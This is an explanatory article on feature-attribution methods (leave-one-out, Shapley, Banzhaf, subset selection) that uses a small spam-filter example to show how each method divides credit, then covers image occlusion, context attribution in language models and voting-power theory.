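# Leave-one-out, Shapley, Banzhaf and subset selection in feature attribution: fairness and cost

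## What does a feature attribution summarise?

A feature attribution explains a machine learning model's output by giving each input feature a score for its part in producing that output. A feature can be a word in an email, a column in a patient's record or a patch of an image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the scores as distributing "credit (or blame)" for a prediction among the features. Most methods are local, meaning they explain a single prediction, such as why a filter marked a particular email as spam. Global methods describe a model's behaviour across a whole dataset.

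A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so each product is a natural score for its feature. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this score measures the feature's contribution relative to a value of zero, which may not be the comparison anyone cares about. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have no such separate products. In these models, a feature may raise the output only when certain other features are present, and there are too many operations for anyone to find a feature's role by inspecting the parameters.

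Many attribution methods hide some of the features, run the model again, and record how the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 existing methods that work this way and called them removal-based explanations. The methods use the reasoning that John Stuart Mill called the method of difference, which tests whether a circumstance caused an outcome by comparing a case that has the circumstance with an otherwise similar case that lacks it. Some well-known attribution methods instead calculate the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and this comparison does not cover them.

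### Three choices

Attribution methods frequently disagree about the same prediction, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes, and agreement between two of them does not show that either is faithful to the model. For removal-based methods, at least, it is possible to say where the differences come from. Covert and colleagues showed that three choices determine each method:

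1. The removal rule is the convention for hiding a feature.
2. The output watched is the quantity that the analyst records as features come and go.
3. The aggregator is the rule that turns the model's outputs on many feature subsets into one score per feature or one chosen subset.

Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining existing options, and many published methods are similar. For instance, Occlusion and RISE both explain image classifiers by setting pixels to zero and analysing the model's prediction, so they differ only in their aggregators.

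Analysts usually attribute the prediction itself, or a simple function of it such as the log-odds. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of decision models, attributes the probability of whichever outcome the model predicted on the full input. Analysts can also attribute the model's accuracy, and this choice can reverse the sign of a feature's score. Suppose a legitimate email contains a word that raises its spam score. The word gets positive credit if the analyst attributes the spam score, but negative credit if the analyst attributes the filter's accuracy on that email, because the filter would have done better without the word.

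With a removal rule and an output settled, every subset of features has a number attached. Write N for the set of all d features and S for any subset of N. The value of S, written u(S), is the model's output when only the features in S are available and the rest are hidden. So u(N) is the ordinary output on the full input, and u(∅) is the output with everything hidden. When a feature i joins a subset S that lacked it, the value changes by

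u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S),

which is the marginal contribution of i to S. A feature has one marginal contribution for every subset of the other features, and these need not agree with one another. All four aggregators in this comparison start from the same function u.

### What it means to hide a feature

Most models cannot run with part of the input missing, so hiding a feature means replacing its value. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three popular ways to do this. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe all three as one procedure that keeps the real values of the features in S, draws values for the others from some distribution, and averages the model's output over the draws. The baseline rule always uses the same replacement, such as a zero, a grey pixel or the column's mean. The marginal rule draws replacements from the data regardless of the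 values of the features in S, in practice by copying them from other rows. The conditional rule draws replacements according to how likely they are given the values of the features in S. For example, if S includes a patient's weight, the replacement for body mass index (BMI) has to be plausible for that weight.

The baseline rule needs only one model run per subset, but its scores depend on what the baseline values represent. Chen and colleagues consider a linear model with height, weight and gender as features, explained for a male patient against a baseline of all zeros. If male is coded as 0, gender gets a score of 0. If male is coded as 1, and the coefficients are changed to keep every prediction the same, gender gets a score of −10. A better baseline is hard to choose because tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes.

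The marginal rule avoids reliance on a single baseline, but it runs the model on improbable inputs, such as one patient's weight combined with another patient's BMI. The conditional rule keeps the inputs realistic, but it can give credit to features that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that made no explicit use of BMI. The conditional rule still gave BMI high importance because it was correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which did influence the prediction. The conditional rule is also hard to carry out. If the available feature is a height of 5.879 feet, the dataset may contain nobody else of exactly that height to average over, so analysts usually have to fit another model to estimate u(S). This difficulty may be part of why analysts tend to use the marginal rule in practice. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*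 (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for tree-based models, default to the marginal rule.

The marginal and conditional rules coincide when the features are independent, but Sarpong and Commey note that they otherwise lead to different scores. Researchers still disagree over which to prefer. Covert and colleagues favour the conditional rule, arguing that only it respects the laws of probability, given the true data distribution. Chen and colleagues defend both rules for different questions. They say the marginal rule helps someone debugging the model's formula, while the conditional rule helps someone asking what information the model depends on, including information that reaches it through a correlated feature. Chen and colleagues' view seems more useful, because a person checking for hidden reliance on a protected characteristic and a person checking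 code want to know different things.

An aggregator takes u as given, so none of this directly affects the choice of aggregator. The comparison below therefore fixes the removal rule and varies only the aggregator.

### A spam filter with four words

A small example shows the differences. Suppose a spam filter gives a score in points to an email containing the words A, B, C and D. The score depends only on which of these words occur, so hiding a word means deleting it, which is a baseline rule with "absent" as the baseline. Hiding words can be harder with a language model, which may behave erratically on text containing substitutes, as *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) warns.

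The filter comes in two versions. The all-of model gives 24 points only if A, B and C are all present, which might suit three words that are suspicious only as a phrase. The any-of model gives 24 points if at least one of A, B and C is present, which might suit three names for the same dubious product. Both versions add 7 points for D, whatever else the email contains. The table gives u(S) for all 16 subsets; the rows for one word and for two words of A, B and C each stand for three combinations.

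| Available from A, B and C | All-of model, without D | All-of model, with D | Any-of model, without D | Any-of model, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Any one word | 0 | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| Any two words | 0 | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| All three words | 24 | 31 | 24 | 31 |

Both models score 0 with no words and 31 with all four. Testing only the empty email and the full one would not distinguish them, although their scores differ by 24 points on 12 of the 16 subsets.

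Attribution is difficult when a feature's marginal contribution depends on which other features are present. D is easy to score because it adds 7 points to every subset in both models. A adds 24 points in the all-of model only when B and C are both present, and in the any-of model only when both are absent. Otherwise it adds nothing. Both 24 and 0 are therefore correct values for A's contribution in each model, depending on the subset, and a single score for A must be one of them or some average of the two.

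Another removal rule would change the table. If D occurred in half of all emails, the marginal rule would add 3.5 points for D to every subset without D. If every email containing A also contained B and C, the conditional rule would raise the all-of model's value for A alone from 0 to at least 24. The example uses the deletion rule, which does not depend on other emails, so any difference between two explanations of the same model comes from the aggregator.

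### From sixteen numbers to four

With four words, the table is a complete explanation, and a patient reader needs no summary. Larger inputs soon require one, because each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. A set of d features has 2^d subsets, which is 1,024 for ten features, about a million for twenty and over a billion for thirty. An image cut into a 14 by 14 grid of patches has around 10^59 subsets.

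Such a table is too large to read, and beyond a few dozen features it is also too large to compute unless the model has special structure. Each entry requires one model evaluation, meaning one computation of u(S) for one subset. The audit of decision models mentioned earlier used at most 512 subsets per explanation for one of its methods, which covers every subset of at most nine features. An explanation therefore has to condense the table. Four scores cannot in general preserve sixteen separate values, so condensing loses information, and the aggregators differ in what they keep.

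Sharing 31 points among four words is a version of a long-standing problem in cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members produce together. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day, and ask what each employee should be paid. In feature attribution, the features correspond to the employees and u(S) to the profit.

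An attribution is called "fair" when its division of credit satisfies certain stated conditions, for instance that two features with identical marginal contributions get identical scores. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) uses the word in this sense. Fairness in the sense of treating people equally is a different subject, but the two are easy to confuse because they share some tools. For example, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) is about the equal treatment of people, and it also defines the Shapley value. A lending model that marks down women can have a fair attribution, one that assigns gender its due share of the credit for a refusal. The attribution may even help to expose the discrimination, but its fairness is not evidence that the model is fair to applicants.

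Four ways of condensing the table are compared below:

- Leave-one-out, which researchers call occlusion when the features are regions of an image, scores a feature by the drop in value when that feature alone disappears from the full input.
- The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced to game theory in 1953, is a feature's marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added.
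- The Banzhaf value, which grew out of a 1964 index of voting power, is a feature's marginal contribution averaged over all subsets of the other features, each counted equally.
- Subset selection searches for a small set of features that preserves the output on its own, or whose removal destroys it.

For the spam email, leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value each produce four numbers, one per word, while subset selection produces a list of words without numbers.

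## What does removing one feature at a time measure?

The leave-one-out score of feature i is the drop in value when i alone is hidden:

u(N) − u(N \ {i}),

where N \ {i} means every feature except i. This is the marginal contribution of i to the set of all the other features, and no other subset affects the score. The analyst runs the model once on the full input and once more for each feature, so d features cost d + 1 model evaluations. The spam email needs five of the sixteen entries in its table.

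In the all-of model, the full email scores 31. Without A it scores 7, so A gets 24, as do B and C. D gets 7. These four scores add up to 79, which is 48 more than the email's score. In the any-of model, deleting A changes nothing because B and C still trigger the 24 points. A, B and C therefore get 0 each, D gets 7, and no word gets credit for the other 24 points.

In the all-of model, the 24 points require all three words, so deleting any one of them loses all 24, and leave-one-out counts the same points three times. In the any-of model, any one of the words is enough for the 24 points, so deleting just one changes nothing. Deleting all three lowers the score by 24, so the three zeros don't mean that the filter ignores A, B and C.

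Redundancy is also a problem when a model's output levels off, or saturates. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates this with a small network that has two inputs, both set to 1. Setting just one of them to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so removing one at a time gives neither input any credit. The gradient at that point is also zero, so a simple gradient method would not credit them either.

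### Adding one feature to an empty input

The mirror image of leave-one-out starts with everything hidden and makes one feature available:

u({i}) − u(∅).

This also costs d + 1 evaluations. In the example it swaps the two patterns of scores:

| Word | All-of model, removed from full email | All-of model, added to empty email | Any-of model, removed from full email | Any-of model, added to empty email |
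|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, each | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sum of the four scores | 79 | 7 | 7 | 79 |

If all features behaved like D, which gets 7 in every column, the choice between these two scores would not matter.

Interaction terms explain the other rows. An interaction term is the part of the value that appears only when every feature in a given group is present. The all-of model has a term of 24 for the group A, B and C, and one of 7 for D alone. Deleting a feature removes every term whose group contains it, so its leave-one-out score is the sum of those terms. In the any-of model, A, B and C each have a term of 24. Each pair of them has a term of −24, because two words together still add 24 points, not 48, and the group of three has a term of +24. Deleting A removes its own term, two pair terms and the three-word term, so its leave-one-out score is 24 −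 24 − 24 + 24 = 0. Adding A to an empty email adds only its own term of 24.

Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as an estimate of the Shapley value from a single subset, and they call it unbiased when the hidden features are independent of the rest. The all-of model shows that independence is not enough to make it unbiased. If the words occurred independently across emails, leave-one-out would still give A 24. Six of A's eight marginal contributions are 0, so any average that gives them weight, as the Shapley value does, must be lower than 24.

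Computing both scores takes 2d + 2 evaluations. If a feature's two scores differ, it interacts with other features, but it may also interact with them when the scores are equal. Suppose a third filter gave 24 points when at least two of A, B and C were present, and 0 otherwise. Deleting one word from the full email would leave the total at 24, and adding one word to an empty email would leave it at 0. Both scores would therefore be 0 for all three words. A word's effect would appear only when it was added to a subset of intermediate size.

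### Sliding a grey square across an image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion, the image version of leave-one-out, to check whether a classifier was finding the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. The procedure, which *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) also sets out, is as follows:

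1. Run the classifier on the whole image and note the probability of the correct class.
2. Cover one part of the image with a grey square and run the classifier again.
3. Record the change at the position of the square.
4. Move the square by a fixed step, from left to right and top to bottom, until it has passed over the whole image.

The recorded changes form a heat map. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the classifier's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, although the text on the car produced the strongest response in its last convolutional layer. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model was locating the objects, though they based this on three example images.

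Covering every possible position is slow, because a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels and a square centred on each would need its own evaluation. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) instead moved a 29 by 29 patch three pixels at a time, which gave 4,356 positions, and then enlarged the resulting 66 by 66 map to the size of the image.

The size of the patch changes the result. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) found that the map concentrated on the main subject of a photograph only when the patches were large. In *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), the area around a flame marked as evidence for the prediction "match stick" grew with the patch. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 a good trade-off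 between sharp results and a smooth appearance. That judgement concerns how the map looks and does not establish that the map is faithful to the model.

The spam filter suggests why patch size matters so much. In the any-of model, hiding one or two of A, B and C changes nothing, while hiding all three lowers the output by 24. Neighbouring pixels often carry similar information, so a small patch probably leaves enough visible for the classifier to use. A large patch can credit features that did not contribute to the change. If one patch covers both C and D in the any-of model, the output falls by 7 and C shares the score, although D alone caused the drop. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves more generally that patch occlusion credits a pixel with interactions that do not involve it.

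*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) makes the same compromise for models that detect depression from recordings of brain activity. It sets short stretches of each channel to zero, choosing a length short enough to avoid blurring local patterns but long enough to disturb patterns spread over time. The method also requires choosing what to put in place of the removed data. In images, grey squares can create visual artefacts, so *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) mentions inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content.

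### Permutation tests and retraining

Covert and colleagues show that several methods with other names also use leave-one-out as their aggregator. A permutation test shuffles one feature's values across the rows of a dataset and measures how much accuracy the model loses. This is leave-one-out with the marginal removal rule, applied to accuracy over the whole dataset. PredDiff applies leave-one-out to single predictions with the conditional rule. CXPlain trains a second model to predict leave-one-out scores, so it can explain a new input without hiding each feature in turn.

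Feature ablation, or LOCO, retrains the model without the feature and compares the two models' accuracy. Scoring all d features takes d additional training runs. A lending model retrained without income may learn to use job title instead. A low score then means other features can replace income, though the original model may have relied on it heavily.

### Why use it, given these failures?

Some people want to know the effect of a single deletion. Suppose the sender of the spam email is willing to give up one word. In the all-of model, deleting A, B or C lowers the score by 24, so any of them is a good choice. In the any-of model, only deleting D helps. Leave-one-out measures these effects exactly, whereas a score averaged over many subsets would also reflect emails the sender doesn't intend to write. However, leave-one-out scores can't be added to predict the effect of several deletions.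 Removing both A and B from the all-of email lowers its score by 24, not 48.

The other advantage is cost. Covert and colleagues find that removing or adding features individually are the only summaries in their survey that need just one subset per feature. Without special assumptions about the model, the exact Shapley value requires all 2^d subsets. For the image of 14 by 14 patches, leave-one-out takes 197 evaluations instead of around 10^59. The result is exact for the chosen removal rule, with no sampling error. (How far small changes to the input or the model move the scores is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

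### Leaving passages out of a language model's prompt

People who give a language model documents along with a question may want to know which passages influenced the answer, a problem called context attribution. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses leave-one-out for this. It keeps the model's original response fixed, deletes one sentence or paragraph from the context, and calculates how much the log-probability of that response falls. Contexts in its tests averaged about 40 to 50 passages, and each deletion required another run of a model with 70 billion parameters or more. At that scale, even d + 1 evaluations can take far more compute than producing the answer, so AttriBoT combines four shortcuts.

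Caching reduces computation without changing the scores, apart from rounding errors. These models process text from left to right, so deleting the tenth sentence does not affect the calculations for the first nine, and AttriBoT reuses them. This halves the computation in theory and gave a speed-up of about 1.6 times in practice. Hierarchical attribution first deletes whole paragraphs one at a time, keeps the few with the highest scores, perhaps two out of ten, and then tests their individual sentences.

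The other two shortcuts use a smaller "proxy" model from the same family. Proxy modelling computes all the scores with the small model, using the large model's response. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. Pruning uses the small model only to discard unpromising passages, and the large model then scores the rest. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring passages included 85% of the passages that stood out in the large model's scores.

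Combining the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so that attributing a response is about 30 times faster than generating it. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by checking how highly AttriBoT ranked the passages with unusually high exact scores. With the same amount of compute, it generally did better than attention weights, gradients, text similarity and ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of random deletions. Because this test used exact leave-one-out as the standard, it shows only that AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out well, not that leave-one-out is the right measure. Liu and colleagues also compared the rankings with sentences that people had marked as important in HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. A 300-fold speed-up lowered mean average precision, which measures how near the top the marked sentences rank, by only 10%.

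Hierarchical attribution assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Strong interactions between sentences would violate this assumption. If A, B and C were three sentences of one paragraph, their scores would add up to 72 in the all-of model and 0 in the any-of model, while the paragraph would score 24 in both. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between paragraph scores and summed sentence scores on HotpotQA, which suggests that such cases are rare within its paragraphs. Duplicates in different places are a bigger concern, because a search system may retrieve the same information twice, and removing one copy then barely changes the response. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend deleting duplicates first, but the problem could presumably remain when two differently worded passages state the same fact.

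In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee rather than a shortcut that only works well in tests. Their algorithm fades passages out gradually, measures how the output responds to random combinations of small changes, and uses these measurements to estimate every leave-one-out value at once. For a given accuracy, the number of calls to the model does not grow with the length of the prompt if the model is "stable", meaning roughly that the higher-order effects of fading passages shrink quickly. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary evaluation and needs access to the model's internals. Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on one prompt with 12 passages and a 1-billion-parameter model, and concede that exact leave-one-out may be faster in that setting.

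Other recent work applies single deletions to new questions. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) deletes individual sentences from stories and TED talks to measure how much harder the later text becomes to predict. A sentence's position mattered only through its distance from the text being predicted, except for a small extra effect for the first sentence or two of a story. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) uses deletions to look for claims in an answer that the supplied documents do not support. It records the largest drop caused by removing one chunk. It also records the mean drop and the average of the two largest drops, because a claim may rest on several passages.

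Deletion seems less suited to telling whether an answer came from the documents or from what the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts AttriBoT to this task. It sets negative scores to zero and credits the context only for passages with at least an average share of the total. Two copies of a decisive passage could both score 0, and their content would then count as something the model already knew.

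*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested leave-one-out on a similar task with six models. It measured how often the score ranks a randomly chosen case of one kind above a randomly chosen case of the other, where guessing gives 0.5. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667, and removing the whole context did somewhat better, at 0.619 to 0.751. The paper's explanation is that removing a passage withdraws support from every candidate answer at once, without forcing a choice between them. Redundancy may also contribute. If the model has already stored the fact from training, that works like a second copy of the passage, which editing the prompt can't remove.

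## How do the Shapley and Banzhaf values average over subsets?

Leave-one-out uses only one of a feature's marginal contributions. In the spam email, each word has eight, and with d features, each feature has 2^(d−1). The Shapley and Banzhaf values both average over all of them, but with different weights.

The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)] / [d × C(d − 1, |S|)],

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The Banzhaf value weights every subset equally:

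ψᵢ = Σ [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)] / 2^(d−1).

In the all-of model, A adds 24 points to {B, C} and to {B, C, D}, and nothing to the other six subsets. A's Banzhaf value is therefore 24 × 2/8 = 6. The Shapley formula gives {B, C} a weight of 1/12 and {B, C, D} a weight of 1/4, which add up to 1/3, so A's Shapley value is 8. In the any-of model, A adds 24 points only to the empty subset and to {D}. The weights of those two subsets also add up to 1/3 under Shapley and 1/4 under Banzhaf, so A's Shapley value is again 8 and its Banzhaf value is again 6.

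| Word | Shapley, either model | Banzhaf, either model | Leave-one-out, all-of model | Leave-one-out, any-of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, each | 8 | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sum of the four scores | 31 | 25 | 79 | 7 |

Both averages avoid the extremes of leave-one-out, but D has the lowest Shapley value of the four words and the highest Banzhaf value. Each average also gives the same four scores to two filters that behave very differently.

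### Sharing a prize and swinging a vote

Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, report that game theorists usually interpret the Shapley value as a player's expected share of a fixed prize, which is the total that all the players earn together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", where a coalition is any group of players.

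The idea behind the Banzhaf value dates from 1946, when Lionel Penrose measured a voter's power as the chance of being on the winning side minus one half, assuming that everyone else votes at random. In a committee of three that decides by majority, a member's vote settles the result only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. When the other two agree, the member votes with them half the time. The member's chance of being on the winning side is therefore 3/4, and Penrose's measure is 1/4. In 1952 he doubled the measure, which makes it equal to the chance of casting the deciding vote, here 1/2.

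Penrose's work was little known when John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented the idea in an article that Felsenthal and Machover date to 1965 and others to 1964. The US Supreme Court had ruled that people's votes should have equal worth as far as possible, and Banzhaf wanted to show the flaw in giving legislators different numbers of votes to achieve this. He counted the voting combinations in which a legislator could change the outcome by switching sides. The Banzhaf value extends this count from yes-or-no decisions to any function u.

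According to Felsenthal and Machover, researchers spent decades confusing influence over a result with a share of a prize. One of their examples is a committee that changes from majority rule to unanimity. The change surely affects each member's power over decisions, but the Shapley value is 1/n for each of n members under both rules, because the total is fixed and members with identical roles get equal shares. With three members, each member's Banzhaf value falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

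The same thing happens with spam filters. The all-of model is a unanimity rule for A, B and C, while the earlier filter that needs at least two of the three words is a majority rule. Suppose the majority filter also gives the usual 7 points for D. In that filter, A adds 24 points whenever exactly one of B and C is present, which is the case in four of the eight subsets. Its Banzhaf value is therefore 12, twice its value in the all-of model, while its Shapley value is still 8. The four Banzhaf values add up to 43, which is 12 more than the email's score.

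Rescaling Banzhaf values so that they add up to the right total can distort them. Felsenthal and Machover object to the equivalent practice in voting because a voter's rescaled index can fall when the voter's actual power rises. In the example, making the scores add up to 31 would raise D's score to 8.68 in the all-of model and lower it to 5.05 under majority rule, although D adds exactly 7 points to every email in both.

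### Orders and subsets

The weights in the Shapley formula come from counting orders. All features start hidden and become available one at a time, in random order. Feature i is equally likely to take any position in the order, so the number of features already present when it arrives is equally likely to be any number from 0 to d − 1. Each subset size therefore gets a total weight of 1/d, which the subsets of that size share equally. The four words have 24 possible orders. A comes after both B and C in eight of them, which again gives 24 × 8/24 = 8 in the all-of model.

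For the Banzhaf value, toss a fair coin for each of the other features to decide whether it is present. Every subset is then equally likely, and a subset size gets more weight the more subsets it has. Covert and colleagues trace this contrast between orders and subsets to a 1979 paper by Dubey and Shapley. With four features, the weights are as follows:

| Other features present | Number of subsets | Shapley weight of each subset | Shapley weight of the size | Banzhaf weight of each subset | Banzhaf weight of the size |
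|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The difference is much larger with 100 features, because the great majority of subsets contain about half of them:

| Other features present | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 10% | practically 0 |
| 10 to 39 | 30% | 2.2% |
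| 40 to 59 | 20% | 95.6% |
| 60 to 89 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 90 to 99 | 10% | practically 0 |

For a photograph divided into 100 patches, the leave-one-out score has a weight of 1% in a patch's Shapley value and 1/2^99, or about 10^−30, in its Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value depends almost entirely on how the classifier responds when roughly half of the patches are hidden, which is a problem if the removal rule produces images that the classifier handles erratically. The Shapley value uses such images too, but it also gives substantial weight to images with almost none or almost all of the patches hidden.

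Shapley derived his value from a short list of axioms, and the orders are a convenient way to calculate the weights. The filter receives the whole email at once, so features don't actually arrive in any order. This doesn't refute the Shapley value, but it does mean that the story about orders is no argument for it. Banzhaf made a similar complaint about Shapley's approach to voting, saying that it attached importance to the order in which legislators join a coalition. Felsenthal and Machover think this complaint rests on a misunderstanding, and they also reject the common belief that the Shapley value is justified only if players join in random order.

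### How the methods divide an interaction term

Interaction terms explain when Shapley and Banzhaf will disagree, and by how much. Write m(T) for the interaction term of a group T, and t for the number of features in the group. Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend, and *The Weighted Möbius Score* (2023) shows that it is the same as the Möbius coefficient used in mathematics. To calculate it, add up the values of all the subsets of T, with a minus sign for every subset whose size differs from t by an odd number. For A and B in the any-of model this gives

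m({A, B}) = u({A, B}) − u({A}) − u({B}) + u(∅) = 24 − 24 − 24 + 0 = −24.

The shares then follow in three steps:

1. The value of any subset S is the sum of the interaction terms of all the groups that lie entirely within S.
2. When feature i joins S, the only new terms are those of groups that contain i and whose other members are already in S. The marginal contribution of i is the sum of these terms, as *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) also derives.
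3. Averaging the marginal contributions therefore counts m(T) only for the subsets that contain the other t − 1 members of T. The share of m(T) that goes to i is the total weight of those subsets.

Under Shapley, this share is 1/t, the chance that i comes last among the t members in a random order. Under Banzhaf, it is 1/2^(t−1), the chance that t − 1 coins all come up heads. Leave-one-out counts every term that involves i in full, so the share is 1. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026), which applies these methods to valuing items in a memory, gives the same shares for Shapley and Banzhaf.

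| Features in the group | Share for each under Shapley | Share for each under Banzhaf | Share for each under leave-one-out | Total that Banzhaf hands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 | 1 | about 1/51 |

In the all-of model, A belongs to one group of three members with a term of 24, so it gets 24/3 = 8 under Shapley and 24/4 = 6 under Banzhaf. In the any-of model, its own term, its two pair terms and the three-word term give 24 − 12 − 12 + 8 = 8 under Shapley and 24 − 12 − 12 + 6 = 6 under Banzhaf.

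The first two rows of the table are identical for Shapley and Banzhaf, so the two values can differ only when three or more features interact. Such interactions are often absent with tabular data. *InstaSHAP* cites several studies in which models made only of single-feature and pairwise functions matched the best accuracy on many tabular datasets. For these models, Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal under the baseline or marginal rule if the analyst attributes the model's raw sum. Converting the sum to a probability can create interactions among three or more features. The conditional rule can also create them, because every available feature may then affect the estimate of a missing one.

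The gap grows quickly with larger groups. If the all-of model required ten words for its 24 points, each word would have a Shapley value of 2.4 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.05, so the ten Banzhaf values would add up to less than half a point. These small values are a reasonable measure of how much one word matters when a coin flip decides whether to include each of the others, since all nine would rarely be included together. They would be a poor explanation of why the email got those 24 points.

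### Why the all-of and any-of models get the same scores

Every function u has a "dual", which records how much value is lost when a subset disappears from the full input:

u*(S) = u(N) − u(N \ S).

In the all-of model, deleting one or more of A, B and C loses 24 points, and deleting D loses another 7. So u* is 24 if S contains at least one of A, B and C, plus 7 if it contains D, which is the any-of model. Likewise, the dual of the any-of model is the all-of model.

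Now compare the marginal contributions. When i joins S in the dual, the change is

u*(S ∪ {i}) − u*(S) = u(N \ S) − u(N \ (S ∪ {i})),

which is the marginal contribution of i, in the original function, to all the other features that are not in S. A feature thus has the same list of marginal contributions in both functions, but each one moves to the opposite subset. What A adds to {B, C} in the all-of model, it adds to {D} in the any-of model.

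Any average that gives opposite subsets equal weight produces the same scores for a function and its dual. The Banzhaf value does this because all its weights are equal, and the Shapley value does because a subset of size s has the same weight as one of size d − 1 − s. For the Shapley value, reversing every feature order turns one calculation into the other. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on the full set of other features and none on the empty set, so it can give the two models different scores.

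The sender of the email can't tell from a Shapley value of 8 whether deleting A will lower the score by 24 points or not at all. A better estimate wouldn't help, because 8 is the exact value in both cases. *InstaSHAP* also proves a related limit under the conditional rule, where Shapley values are enough to settle every hypothesis about a class of models only if none of those models contains interactions. It adds that the values do not separate synergy, where features contribute more together, from redundancy, where they overlap.

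*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) uses a version of the Banzhaf value in which each feature is present independently with a chosen probability p, which need not be one half. A then scores 24p² in the all-of model, where it matters only if B and C are both present, and 24(1 − p)² in the any-of model, where it matters only if both are absent. The two filters therefore get different scores unless p is one half. With p = 0.9, the scores are 19.44 and 0.24. As p approaches 1, the scores approach those of leave-one-out, so the analyst has to decide how much of the input should usually remain.

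The biased coin gives another way to reach the Shapley value. A group of t features passes on a share of p^(t−1) to each member, and this share averages 1/t over all p between 0 and 1. The difference between the two filters averages out because every p has a counterpart 1 − p that reverses it. Felsenthal and Machover mention that Philip Straffin derived Shapley's index of voting power from an assumption of this type in 1977. They object that using a single probability for all voters treats them as clones. This seems less of a worry for features, where the shared probability is just a way of choosing weights.

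### Fitting an additive model

Analysts can get the same scores by a route that doesn't mention marginal contributions. An additive model predicts the value of a subset by starting from a constant b₀ and adding a fixed number bᵢ for each feature present. Since u usually contains interactions, no choice of numbers will reproduce it exactly. The analyst therefore looks for the numbers that minimise

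Σ π(S) × (b₀ + Σ bᵢ − u(S))²,

where the outer sum runs over all subsets S of N, the inner sum runs over the features in S, and π(S) is a weight that says how much an error on S matters. The fitted bᵢ are the scores. Covert and colleagues collect the weights that lead to familiar aggregators:

- Equal weights for all subsets give the Banzhaf value, as Hammer and Holzman showed in 1992.
- Weights of (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)], known as the Shapley kernel, give the Shapley value, by a result of Charnes and colleagues from 1988.
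- Equal weights for the full input and the subsets missing one feature, with zero for all others, give leave-one-out.

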